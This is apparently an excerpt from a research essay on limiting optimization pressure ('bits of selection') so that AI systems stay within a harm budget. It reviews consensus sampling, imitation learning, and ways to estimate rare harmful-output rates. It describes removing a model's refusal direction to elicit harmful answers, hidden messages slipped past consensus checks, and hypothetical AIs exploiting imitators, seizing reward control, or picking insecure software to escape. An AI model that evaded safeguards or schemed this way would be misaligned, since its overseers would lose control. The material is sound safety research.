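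To be safe, the unit must be long enough to contain every step of any harm that selection could produce. For the grid, this might be a minute, a day or the full period. The table assumes in each case that the base system has a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing any of the harms the unit covers over the full period.

| Unit with a ratio cap of 100 | Total bits over a million minutes | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|
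| Each minute | 6.64 million | Those that one program causes |
| Each day | About 4,600 | Those that build up within a day |
| The full period | 6.64 | All |

The cap is 100 in every row because longer units are fewer but riskier, and the two effects cancel out. With daily units, for example, the base chance of harm is 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ per day and the tolerance is 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ per day. The operator could use best-of-100 once a day or choose between two programs six times a day.

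The daily unit is valid only if something stops harm from building up over several days. Engineers could return batteries, reservoirs and settings to a standard state every night, and the AI could start each morning with no memory of the day before. A software agent's work is harder to reset because it leaves code behind. A flaw introduced on Monday could combine with another introduced on Thursday, even if the agent remembers nothing. Its operator would have to discard or thoroughly re-examine the code between units, or use a longer unit.

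### Dividing the budget between tasks

Decisions also differ in how much they gain from selection and how risky they are. Suppose the operator uses AI for several tasks, and let pᵢ be the base chance that task i causes at least one harm over the whole period. If each harm comes from a single output, the operator can choose any caps rᵢ that satisfy

r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … ≤ D.

To get the most total value, the operator should set the caps so that a little more risk would add the same value in every task. Otherwise, moving risk to tasks where it adds more value would increase the total.

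Suppose the first task is planning maintenance, with p₁ = 10⁻⁶, and the second is controlling the power stations, with p₂ = 10⁻⁴. The tolerance is again 1 percent, and each bit of selection saves £1,000 a day in maintenance and £3,000 a day in control. When value is proportional to bits, the best division gives each task a share of the risk proportional to its value per bit, so maintenance gets a quarter of the 1 percent and control gets three quarters. Dividing each share by the task's base chance of harm gives the task's cap.

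| Rule | Cap for maintenance | Cap for control | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap for both | 99 | 99 | £26,500 |
| Same risk for both | 5,000 | 50 | £29,200 |
| Best division | 2,500 | 75 | £30,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the safer task a much higher cap, which makes the result more sensitive to mistakes about which task is safer. If the true value of p₁ were 10⁻⁵, the limit on total risk would rise to 3.25 percent under the best division, but only to 1.09 percent if both tasks had the same cap. An operator who optimizes the division tends to put the most selection where the risk estimate is lowest, and some estimates are low because they are wrong. Using a cautious upper estimate of each pᵢ is a sensible precaution.

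The constraint also leaves out harms that need one output from each task, such as a maintenance plan that takes a line out of service and a control program that overloads the line next to it. The two caps in the best division multiply to 187,500, so optimization could make a joint harm up to 187,500 times as likely. Even with no other risk, such a harm would need a base probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to stay within the 1 percent tolerance.

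### Bits of selection as bits of output

One objection to quantilizers is that a quantilizer with b bits of selection performs about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that can output only a short message of b bits, up to a fixed number of extra bits, c. The optimizer picks the best of about 2ᵇ possible messages, while the quantilizer samples from the top 1/2ᵇ of its base distribution.

For the first half of the argument, suppose the base distribution favours short outputs, so that every message of b bits has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾. The top 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the distribution then contains only the best such message and outputs at least as good. A quantilizer with b + c bits of selection therefore does at least as well as the optimizer.

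The other half uses a program that lists samples from the base distribution with a fixed pseudorandom generator. About one sample in 2ᵇ is in the top 1/2ᵇ, so the first one should appear within a small multiple of 2ᵇ entries. Its position in the list takes roughly b bits to write down. An optimizer with b + c bits can output that position and an instruction to run the program, which gives it a strategy from the same top fraction as the quantilizer. Its score may be lower than the quantilizer's average if a few outputs score far above the rest of that fraction.

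Both halves depend on the encoding. The optimizer's message must be able to name a program that someone or something will run, and a short program must be able to sample from the base distribution. If the base distribution is a large language model, that program is short only if whatever runs the message already has access to the model. The extra bits also matter a lot for small budgets. If c is 100, the comparison is uninformative for a budget of 6.64 bits but quite accurate for a budget of a million.

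This equivalence concerns performance, but the case for a quantilizer rests on its limit on harm. The equivalence therefore doesn't support the objection that quantilizers are a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea. With p = 10⁻¹⁰ and 20 bits of selection, a quantilizer causes harm in at most about 0.01 percent of decisions. An optimizer limited to 20 bits returns the same best message every time, and that message could be certain to cause harm unless the encoding rules out messages with very low base probabilities. The objection is correct that a small number of bits isn't safe in itself.

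The comparison is more useful for budgets stated per unit of time. A ratio cap of 100 per minute resembles a channel that carries 6.64 bits a minute from an optimizer to the world. That is about 9,600 bits a day, or 830 kilobytes over a million minutes, which is enough for a substantial computer program. If every selection serves the same plan, the system could carry out the ten-step plan, which has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, in ten minutes. A plan with a base probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would take about 25 hours.

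A rate limit therefore determines how soon selection can assemble a plan of a given improbability. It limits the total amount of selection only if the operator also fixes how long selections can build on one another. Narrowing the choice among valid outputs, as Dalrymple has proposed, would reduce the channel's capacity. To stay within a daily limit of 6.64 bits, the operator could use best-of-100 on one program each morning and sample the other 1,439 from the base distribution, provided the nightly reset works.

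## Which base distribution should selection be measured from?

The harm rate p is specific to a base distribution. The formula D/(Tp) no longer limits the harm if the operator takes p from one base and counts bits of selection from another, which is an easy mistake to make with the verifier's check.

### The check is a form of selection

Suppose 1 percent of the control programs that the AI writes pass the check, and one in a billion of all its programs both passes and causes harm. The harm rate among the programs that pass is then 10⁻⁹ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher.

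Discarding the failures divides the probability of every passing program by the pass rate, a, so filtering has a ratio cap of 1/a. Here the cap is 100, or 6.64 bits. Best-of-100 has the same cap, and the operator also has to go through 100 programs on average to find one that passes.

Filtering uses *up to* 6.64 bits because the change in the harm rate depends on how many harmful programs the check rejects. In each row of the table, one program in a billion passes and causes harm.

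| Harm rate before the check | Harmful programs that pass | Harm rate after the check | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | all | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times higher |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | none |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 times lower |

The operator can measure selection from the distribution before or after the check, as long as p is measured from the same one. For a million decisions and a tolerance of 1 percent, the rate of 10⁻⁹ among all programs allows 3.32 bits, and filtering uses 6.64, which leaves −3.32. The rate of 10⁻⁷ among passing programs gives −3.32 bits directly. An operator who used the rate of 10⁻⁹ but forgot to subtract the filter's bits would think 3.32 bits were available for ranking.

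Measuring selection from after the check is usually simpler. The base rate then excludes the harms the check catches, and the budget covers only the ranking. But the operator needs evidence about passing programs in particular. If the evidence is about unfiltered outputs, such as years of experience with programs that engineers wrote, the operator should measure from before the check and count the check's bits toward the budget.

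The operator should also count the bits that filtering uses when the pass rate varies between requests. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small, trusted model as a base and keeping only its valid outputs, such as valid proofs of a theorem it would rarely prove unaided. If the model succeeds once in a trillion tries, filtering uses up to 40 bits, which could turn a harm rate of 10⁻¹⁵ into one in a thousand. A stricter specification can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since a new requirement that halves the pass rate without catching any harm doubles p.

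### Comparing bases by harm and success

A base with a very low harm rate is of little use if it almost never does the task. Under a ratio cap r, the chance of success is at most r · s, where s is the base success rate. Succeeding every time therefore requires a cap of at least 1/s. At that cap, the harm rate could be as high as p/s, where p is the base harm rate.

Suppose an imitation of cautious engineers has a harm rate of 10⁻¹⁰, but only one in 10,000 of its programs saves enough money. Its p/s is 10⁻⁶. A language model fine-tuned for the task has a harm rate of 10⁻⁸ and succeeds one time in ten, so its p/s is 10⁻⁷. The fine-tuned model is the better base here, although one draw from it is a hundred times as likely to be harmful.

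### Imitating people

Human behavior is a natural base distribution because we have a long record of it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. If they are right, p is low for the worst harms. It could still be far too high for an ordinary blackout, because human engineers sometimes cause blackouts.

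Using human behaviour as the base can limit how useful an AI is. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to rewards in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a good guide to normal behaviour there too. The first commenter thought rewards generalize further, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even when it involves steps they would never have taken. That seems right for tasks with a clear result. Selection from a human base can produce such steps, but it requires many bits.

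### Why an imitation may do what people never would

The operator can't sample from the engineers thousands of times a day, so the base has to be a model that imitates them. Training by imitation heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to something they never do.

Suppose the engineers never use a certain switching sequence, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence of the engineers from the model may then be as low as 0.0014 bits, which makes the imitation look excellent. Yet a selector with a ratio cap of 100 could use the sequence in 10 percent of decisions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes the general point that two policies can both be arbitrarily close to the same base while one has an infinite KL divergence from the other. The engineers' own harm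 rate may be much lower than the imitation's, so the operator has to estimate p for the imitation.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. For every explanation of how people act, there is a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and the pursuit of near-maximal reward from then on.
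2. The data can't distinguish the two, because the event has never happened.
3. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which describe the event, the reward and the search for a plan. The imitator therefore gives the variant at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Once the event occurs, a selector with a total KL budget of about Δ bits can switch to pursuing the reward and continue indefinitely.

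The paper considers settings where near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward away from people. The theorem holds no matter how safely the people in the data behaved. More data helps very little, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event. The paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

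If Δ were 100 bits, a budget of 6.64 bits for the whole period would make such a switch extremely unlikely, but a ratio cap of 100 on each decision would allow 100 bits after 16 decisions.

The experiment with the silent teacher tests part of this argument. Its base model was Mixtral, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. A policy that Mixtral follows in about one of every 22,000 conversations uses 10 nats, the smaller of the experiment's two budgets. The paper calls it implausible that real teachers repeatedly say nothing even that often, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89 percent.

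This is suggestive evidence. The agent found a simple behaviour to which Mixtral gave too much probability, and it exploited this with a fairly small budget. But the frequency of silent teachers is a guess, silence isn't a catastrophe, and no one can run the idealized imitator. The theorem also matters in practice only if policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, which the experiment didn't test.

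### Replies and a more cautious imitator

One commenter on LessWrong compared the result to adversarial images, where changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier give almost any answer. They suggested penalizing unusual outputs at several scales, including token by token and in a high-level summary. A conversation full of empty messages would look strange in summary even if each message looked likely given the one before. No one in the discussion had tested the suggestion.

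*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model instead, training it to give low scores where it is uncertain. A KL penalty greatly improved the system trained with an ordinary reward model, but the system trained with the pessimistic one did better without any penalty, even though it ended up far from the base. Distance from the base is therefore not harmful in itself. However, this approach relies on the reward model giving bad outputs low scores, and a budget is meant for harms that the score leaves out.

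*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes making the imitator "pessimistic". The imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people who produced the data would. A ratio cap relative to the imitator then also holds relative to those people, so their harm rate can serve as p.

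These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. It asks less and less often as it learns. The exact method takes too much computation to run, and the paper has no experiments with it. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but the authors are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important explanations.

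### Fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, which can greatly raise the success rate. But fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of outputs, so it can use up bits just as the check does. An operator who measures from the pretrained model has to count the largest probability ratio that fine-tuning produced as well as the later ranking, while one who measures from the fine-tuned model needs a new estimate of p.

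The old estimate may be badly wrong. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names and it began to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in unrelated conversations. The names were archaic, which the researchers had at first overlooked. Nothing in such data would look harmful to someone inspecting it for safety.

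### Agreement among several models

If no single model is trustworthy enough, the operator can use outputs on which several models agree. In consensus sampling, a method from Kalai and colleagues, the operator assumes that at least m of k models are safe but need not know which. The method draws each candidate from one of the k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the m lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

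Suppose there are three models and two are presumed safe. If they give a program probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 in a million, the method accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83 percent. If two models give it 1 in a million and the third gives it 1,000 in a million, the method accepts it with probability 1/334, or 0.3 percent.

The safety proof starts with the chance of returning an output y in one round. This is the chance of drawing y, which is the average of its k probabilities, times the chance of accepting it, which is the average of its m lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. The product is the average of the m lowest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R times that average. For each harmful output, the m lowest probabilities add up to at most the sum of its probabilities under the m safest models. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that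 the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the m safest models.

In budget terms, the average of the safe models is the base and R is a ratio cap. If the safe models have a harm rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and the operator's budget allows a cap of 100 (6.64 bits), consensus sampling with R = 10 uses 3.32 bits. The operator could use the other 3.32 to choose the best of ten accepted programs.

Kalai and colleagues also bound how much an unsafe model can communicate through one output. If we think of R outputs as drawn from the safe models in advance, the unsafe models can influence only which of these the method returns, or whether it returns none. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so they control at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 3.46 bits for R = 10. This bound applies to each request separately, so a million requests could carry up to about 430 kilobytes.

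### The price of abstaining

How often the method returns nothing depends on how much the models overlap. If Z is the chance of accepting a candidate in one round, the chance of returning nothing after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R. With three models, if the two safe ones share a fifth of their probability, Z is at least 0.1 for any third model. The next table gives the results for Z = 0.1.

| Maximum rounds R | Chance of returning nothing | Most by which risk can rise above the safe average |
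|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.5 |
| 44 | 1% | 9.9 |
| No limit | 0% | 10 |

The last column follows from a sharper result in the same paper, that the risk can never rise by more than a factor of 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues also warn against trying again after the method returns nothing, because two runs with R = 10 amount to one run with R = 20. They prove that no other method can do better on both risk and abstention in the worst case.

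An experiment tested consensus sampling on three sources of images. Two drew ordinary images from the same model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 trials at each setting of R. It returned no image in 37 percent of trials with R = 1, but returned one in every trial with R = 4.

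In a second experiment, with strings of 64 random bits, it suppressed long hidden messages much better than short ones. The safe sources often produce a one-bit message by chance, so agreement among them can't rule it out.

Both tests were favourable to the method because the safe sources were identical or nearly identical. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, even when all are harmless. Short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula, should overlap more. They also suggest having large models write hints for a small trusted model, which would then produce the final output.

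Narang and colleagues found the expected difficulty with real language models. They fine-tuned two models to end each reply with a joke and begin it with a prefix specific to that model. When they applied consensus to whole replies and assumed that only one model was safe, it returned nothing for every request. They then applied consensus to each token, taking the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescaling. A new model trained on the resulting text kept the joke in 94 percent of replies and never used either prefix.

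But the rescaling weakens the guarantee. If the models share 90 percent of their probability at each token, rescaling can raise the probability of a 200-token reply by a factor of 0.9⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 billion. Agreement on each token may work well in practice, but it doesn't limit the probability ratio for a whole reply tightly enough to set a budget.

Another proposed remedy has a similar weakness. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling so that it always returns an output. In the paper's simulations, the original method returned nothing in about 76 percent of runs and an output from a safe model in 13 percent, while the modified method returned an output from a safe model in 77 percent. However, this comparison counts every abstention as a failure, which makes little sense if the operator has a safe alternative. The paper's limit on risk also includes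 an extra term of up to (1 − Z)^R, which is small only when the original method would rarely have abstained.

The operator also can't get the same protection by keeping a system close to all the models in KL divergence. Narang and colleagues prove that this averages the models. If one model makes a token 100 times as likely and another leaves it unchanged, the averaged system still makes it at least 10 times as likely.

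Requiring models to agree, in any form, doesn't help with mistakes they share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that when four models from different families all gave the same answer, it was right 99.5 percent of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 77 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 70 percent on the broader MMLU-Pro. Wrong exam answers aren't harms, but they show that models from different developers can't be treated as independent. If all the models learned to ignore the neighbouring grid, consensus sampling would approve the program that trips it.

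### A random subset of the valid outputs

The operator could also avoid trained models and use a uniform draw from all valid outputs as the base. No one's training data or hidden aims would affect such a draw. But valid programs up to a given length would mostly be close to the maximum length and full of pointless code, so experience with ordinary programs would be little help in estimating p. Direct sampling is also impractical when valid programs are rare.

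In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposes a way to approximate this base using a powerful but untrusted optimizer. The operator chooses a random rule that allows only one in M possible outputs, then asks the optimizer for a valid output that obeys it. The operator can easily check both conditions. The rule can be a random hash function, which assigns each output to one of M groups.

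Suppose h of the N valid outputs are dangerous. The chance that any dangerous output obeys the rule is at most h/M, and the chance that no valid output obeys it is at most M/N. If M is much larger than h and much smaller than N, the optimizer can probably find a valid output but not a dangerous one. With N = 10³⁰, h = 10¹² and M = 10²⁰, the first chance is at most 10⁻⁸ and the second at most 10⁻¹⁰.

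Fischer does not specify how large M should be. He expects a wide range of safe values, because he thinks dangerous outputs must be highly optimized for some other purpose and therefore rare. He suggests estimating N from similar problems with known solutions.

A selection budget gives a more definite answer. If the operator chooses a new rule for every request, each output is allowed with probability 1/M, so it can't be returned more often than that. A uniform draw returns each valid output with probability 1/N, so the ratio is at most N/M. The operator can meet a cap of r by setting M to N/r. In the example, N/M is 10¹⁰, or 33 bits of selection, which is acceptable only because the assumed harm rate h/N is 10⁻¹⁸. The calculation still depends on estimates of N and p, which are hard to obtain for a uniform base.

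### Are dangerous outputs really rare?

The commenter gwern objected that computer systems are normally insecure and that making them secure takes deliberate effort. An ordinary research plan might use popular software with an unsafe default setting, and the resulting leak could release the AI itself. Most valid plans might have some flaw like this without anyone searching for it, in which case Fischer's argument that dangerous outputs are highly optimized wouldn't apply.

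Gwern argued that even a single bit could matter with a base rate this high. If a plan could reasonably use either of two software packages, and only one was secure, an untrustworthy optimizer could choose the insecure one every time.

Fischer replied that defending against accidents and human intruders should be much easier than defending against a superintelligent adversary. For example, the operator could keep the optimizer offline and carry out its plans on other machines. He conceded that his method suits only goals that most valid plans can achieve without dangerous side effects, but he thought removing deliberate sabotage would still be extremely useful. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet despite similar advice.

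Another participant pointed out that one bit of selection lets the optimizer choose between two random valid plans, rather than set any detail of the plan it likes, and Fischer agreed. If half of all valid plans are insecure, at least one of the two will be insecure 75 percent of the time, so the optimizer can raise the risk from 50 to 75 percent, rather than to the 100 percent in gwern's example. With ten plans to choose from, it could reach 99.9 percent.

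This correction doesn't make the method usable for such plans, since a base harm rate of 50 percent is unacceptable even without selection. Gwern's objection is about p. Where unsafe defaults are common, the operator has to rule them out in the specification before any budget can help. That is feasible for defaults that security engineers already know about, and each one the check catches lowers p. It is harder for very ambitious tasks. Another commenter noted that a plan to change the world's balance of power would probably involve inherently dangerous technology, so a large share of the valid plans would be dangerous.

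## How can the base rate of a rare catastrophe be estimated?

The budget depends on p, and so far the operator has assumed a value for it. The simplest way to estimate p is to draw programs from the base distribution, run each one and count the harms. If the rate is one in ten billion, this takes more trials than almost anyone can run. Other methods need far fewer trials, but nearly all require some idea of what the harm looks like.

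### Counting harmless trials

Suppose N independent trials cause no harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence rules out every value of p that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and similar machines, gives the exact bounds for small tests: 13.9 percent after 20 harmless trials and 5.8 percent after 50.

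The next table applies the rule to the running example of a million decisions and a tolerance of 1 percent.

| Harmless trials N | Upper bound on p | Ratio cap r | Bits b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | −6.64 |
| 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 3.32 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 | 6.64 |

Even after three million harmless trials, the operator would have no optimization budget. To justify best-of-100, the operator needs 30 billion harmless trials, which would take about 57,000 years if each trial ran a program on the real grid for one minute.

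The operator needs N = 3rT/D harmless trials, where r is the ratio cap, T is the number of later decisions, and D is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1 percent, this means 300 trials per later decision without selection and 30,000 per decision with best-of-100. The requirement is feasible for smaller deployments. For 1,000 decisions and a tolerance of 10 percent, 300,000 harmless trials are enough to justify a ratio cap of 10.

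The formula has to use the upper bound on p because the point estimate after a clean record is 0/N, or zero, which would allow unlimited selection whether there had been three trials or three billion. A clean record also provides little evidence of how far below the bound the true rate lies. If p were 10⁻⁷, there would still be a 74 percent chance that all three million trials were harmless.

A 95 percent bound can be enough for a tolerance of 1 percent, even though it can fail 5 percent of the time, because a system with a rate far above the bound would very rarely pass the test. Suppose the operator decides in advance to run N trials, to use the system only if all of them are harmless, and to set the cap from 3/N. The chance that the system passes and later causes harm is then at most e^(−Np) · D · Np/3, which peaks at about 0.12 · D when Np = 1. This guarantee doesn't hold if the operator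 keeps testing new systems until one passes.

### What an error in p costs

A tenfold error in p, or in any other input to the formula, changes the budget by 3.32 bits. In the table below, the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ and the operator sets the cap from an estimate that may be wrong.

| Operator's estimate | Ratio cap | Bits | Actual limit on overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 3.32 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
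| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10,000 | 13.29 | 100% |

Overestimating the base rate reduces performance somewhat, while underestimating it by a factor of 100 removes the protection entirely. An error of a factor of 10 would be a good result for most of the methods below.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the harm common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. It has four steps:

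1. Choose a second distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful outputs are much more likely.
2. Draw outputs from the proposal and record which of them are harmful.
3. Give each harmful output x the weight base(x)/prop(x), where prop(x) is its probability under the proposal. Harmless outputs count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of draws.

The average is correct because the weight cancels the change in probability. An output that the proposal makes a thousand times as likely counts for a thousandth as much.

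For example, suppose harmful control programs either trip the neighbouring grid's safety switches, with a base probability of 1 in a million, or slowly overheat a transformer, with a base probability of 9 in a million. The true p is 10⁻⁵. A good proposal might raise these probabilities to 5 percent and 45 percent, so that every harmful program has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 500 of 1,000 draws are then harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of about 3 percent. Direct sampling would need around 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

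Suppose the engineers build the proposal from past cases of tripped switches and don't think of transformers. The proposal produces switch-tripping programs half the time, with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and makes the transformer programs a hundred times less likely than before. A run of 1,000 draws almost always produces about 500 harmful programs, all switch-tripping, and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. About once in 11,000 runs, a transformer program turns up with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10 percent. The method is still right on average over all possible runs, but the operator will do only one run.

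The problem is not visible in a typical run, because the run contains hundreds of harmful examples with identical weights, which usually indicates a reliable estimate. If the proposal gave the transformer programs a probability of exactly zero, even the average over all runs would be wrong.

### Building an unsafe twin of a language model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to chatbots. They first showed why testing one answer per question is misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

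| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: single most likely reply | After 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the rates with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model to use as the proposal distribution. They averaged the model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often, without retraining.

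A strongly altered model gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the weights vary greatly. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the two models close. They could blend the two models' next-token probabilities, which also ensures that every answer the original can give has a nonzero probability. They could also have the unsafe model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, using a standard criterion for reducing the variance of the estimates.

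This method let Angell and colleagues match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It also worked for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, two faults that appear in answers to innocent questions. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The method's accuracy is well supported at rates of 10⁻⁴, but some of its estimates are far lower. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². That figure has no independent check, because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, and by the rule of three even 10,000 harmless answers rule out only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harm.

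The estimates also depend on an AI judge that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. For the harmful requests, the judge was a small language model fine-tuned to grade answers, and for the other faults it was a larger general model. The judge's two kinds of error affect the budget differently. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the measured rate can't fall much below 10⁻⁶ however safe the system is, and the grid operator has no budget. People can correct this by re-examining the flagged outputs. But if the judge misses a kind of harm, nobody has a reason to re-examine those outputs. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and might miss harms produced by a capable misaligned system.

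### Tests at one in a billion

Testing whether a method works for much rarer events requires cases where the true rate is known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with three very small language models. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish words, and measured how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to find the true rates, and picked 256 tokens per source with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to appear even once in direct sampling.

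Two of the four methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the model choose the target token. One treats each position in the input separately, and the other accounts for combinations. The third method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 records yield over four billion artificial cases, some of which may produce the target token. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

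Both search methods did better than recombination, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. The search method that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that considers combinations did best on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless see promise in methods that don't search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a given code, and importance sampling would also fail for a harm with an equally obscure trigger. But the probability of a given code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes this approach further with a method that uses no samples. It is substantially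 more efficient than sampling, but so far only for simple networks with random, untrained weights.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same models and tokens. It objects that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and an estimate of zero places no limit on selection in the budget formula.

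One method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. The copies have to resemble activations that real inputs would cause, but the method can only approximate this.

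Splitting gave the least biased estimates, while recombination tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Which one scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risk may prefer the method that tends to overestimate. That is also the right choice for a budget, unless the overestimate is so large that it leaves no room for useful selection.

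The most accurate results so far come from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Like Angell and colleagues, they study what a model might write in reply to a fixed request, but they retrain a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. The training rewards the copy for moving towards the event, penalizes it for straying from the original, and adjusts the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested the method on 319 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in a short passage. For these events, they could calculate the true rate to within about 1 percent from the model's own next-token probabilities, even when the token never appeared.

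For events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, an early language model, estimates from 128 samples of the trained copy were nearly always within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. An operator could allow for such an error by multiplying the estimate by 15, which would reduce the optimization budget by 3.9 bits. For passages of 50 tokens and rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten in 95 percent of runs, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples, but the method still reduced total computing more than 800-fold.

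Yang and colleagues tested a sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that explores by making small changes to existing outputs. With a comparable amount of computing, it found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When a passage had to contain three particular tokens in any order, the new method was at best 11 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used for training, although these events were also less rare. The method also needs a signal for training the copy toward the event. For an AI agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any delete command, since the harm can't happen without one. An operator who doesn't know what the harm is has no such signal. They also stress that, as with the overlooked transformers, no one can tell from the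 weights of the examples found whether the method has found every kind.

### Forecasting from a small set of requests

These methods mostly estimate the risk for one request or one source of inputs, but the operator's p is an average over all the requests the system will receive. A few unusual requests may account for most of p. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of test requests to predict the risk from the worst requests in a much larger set.

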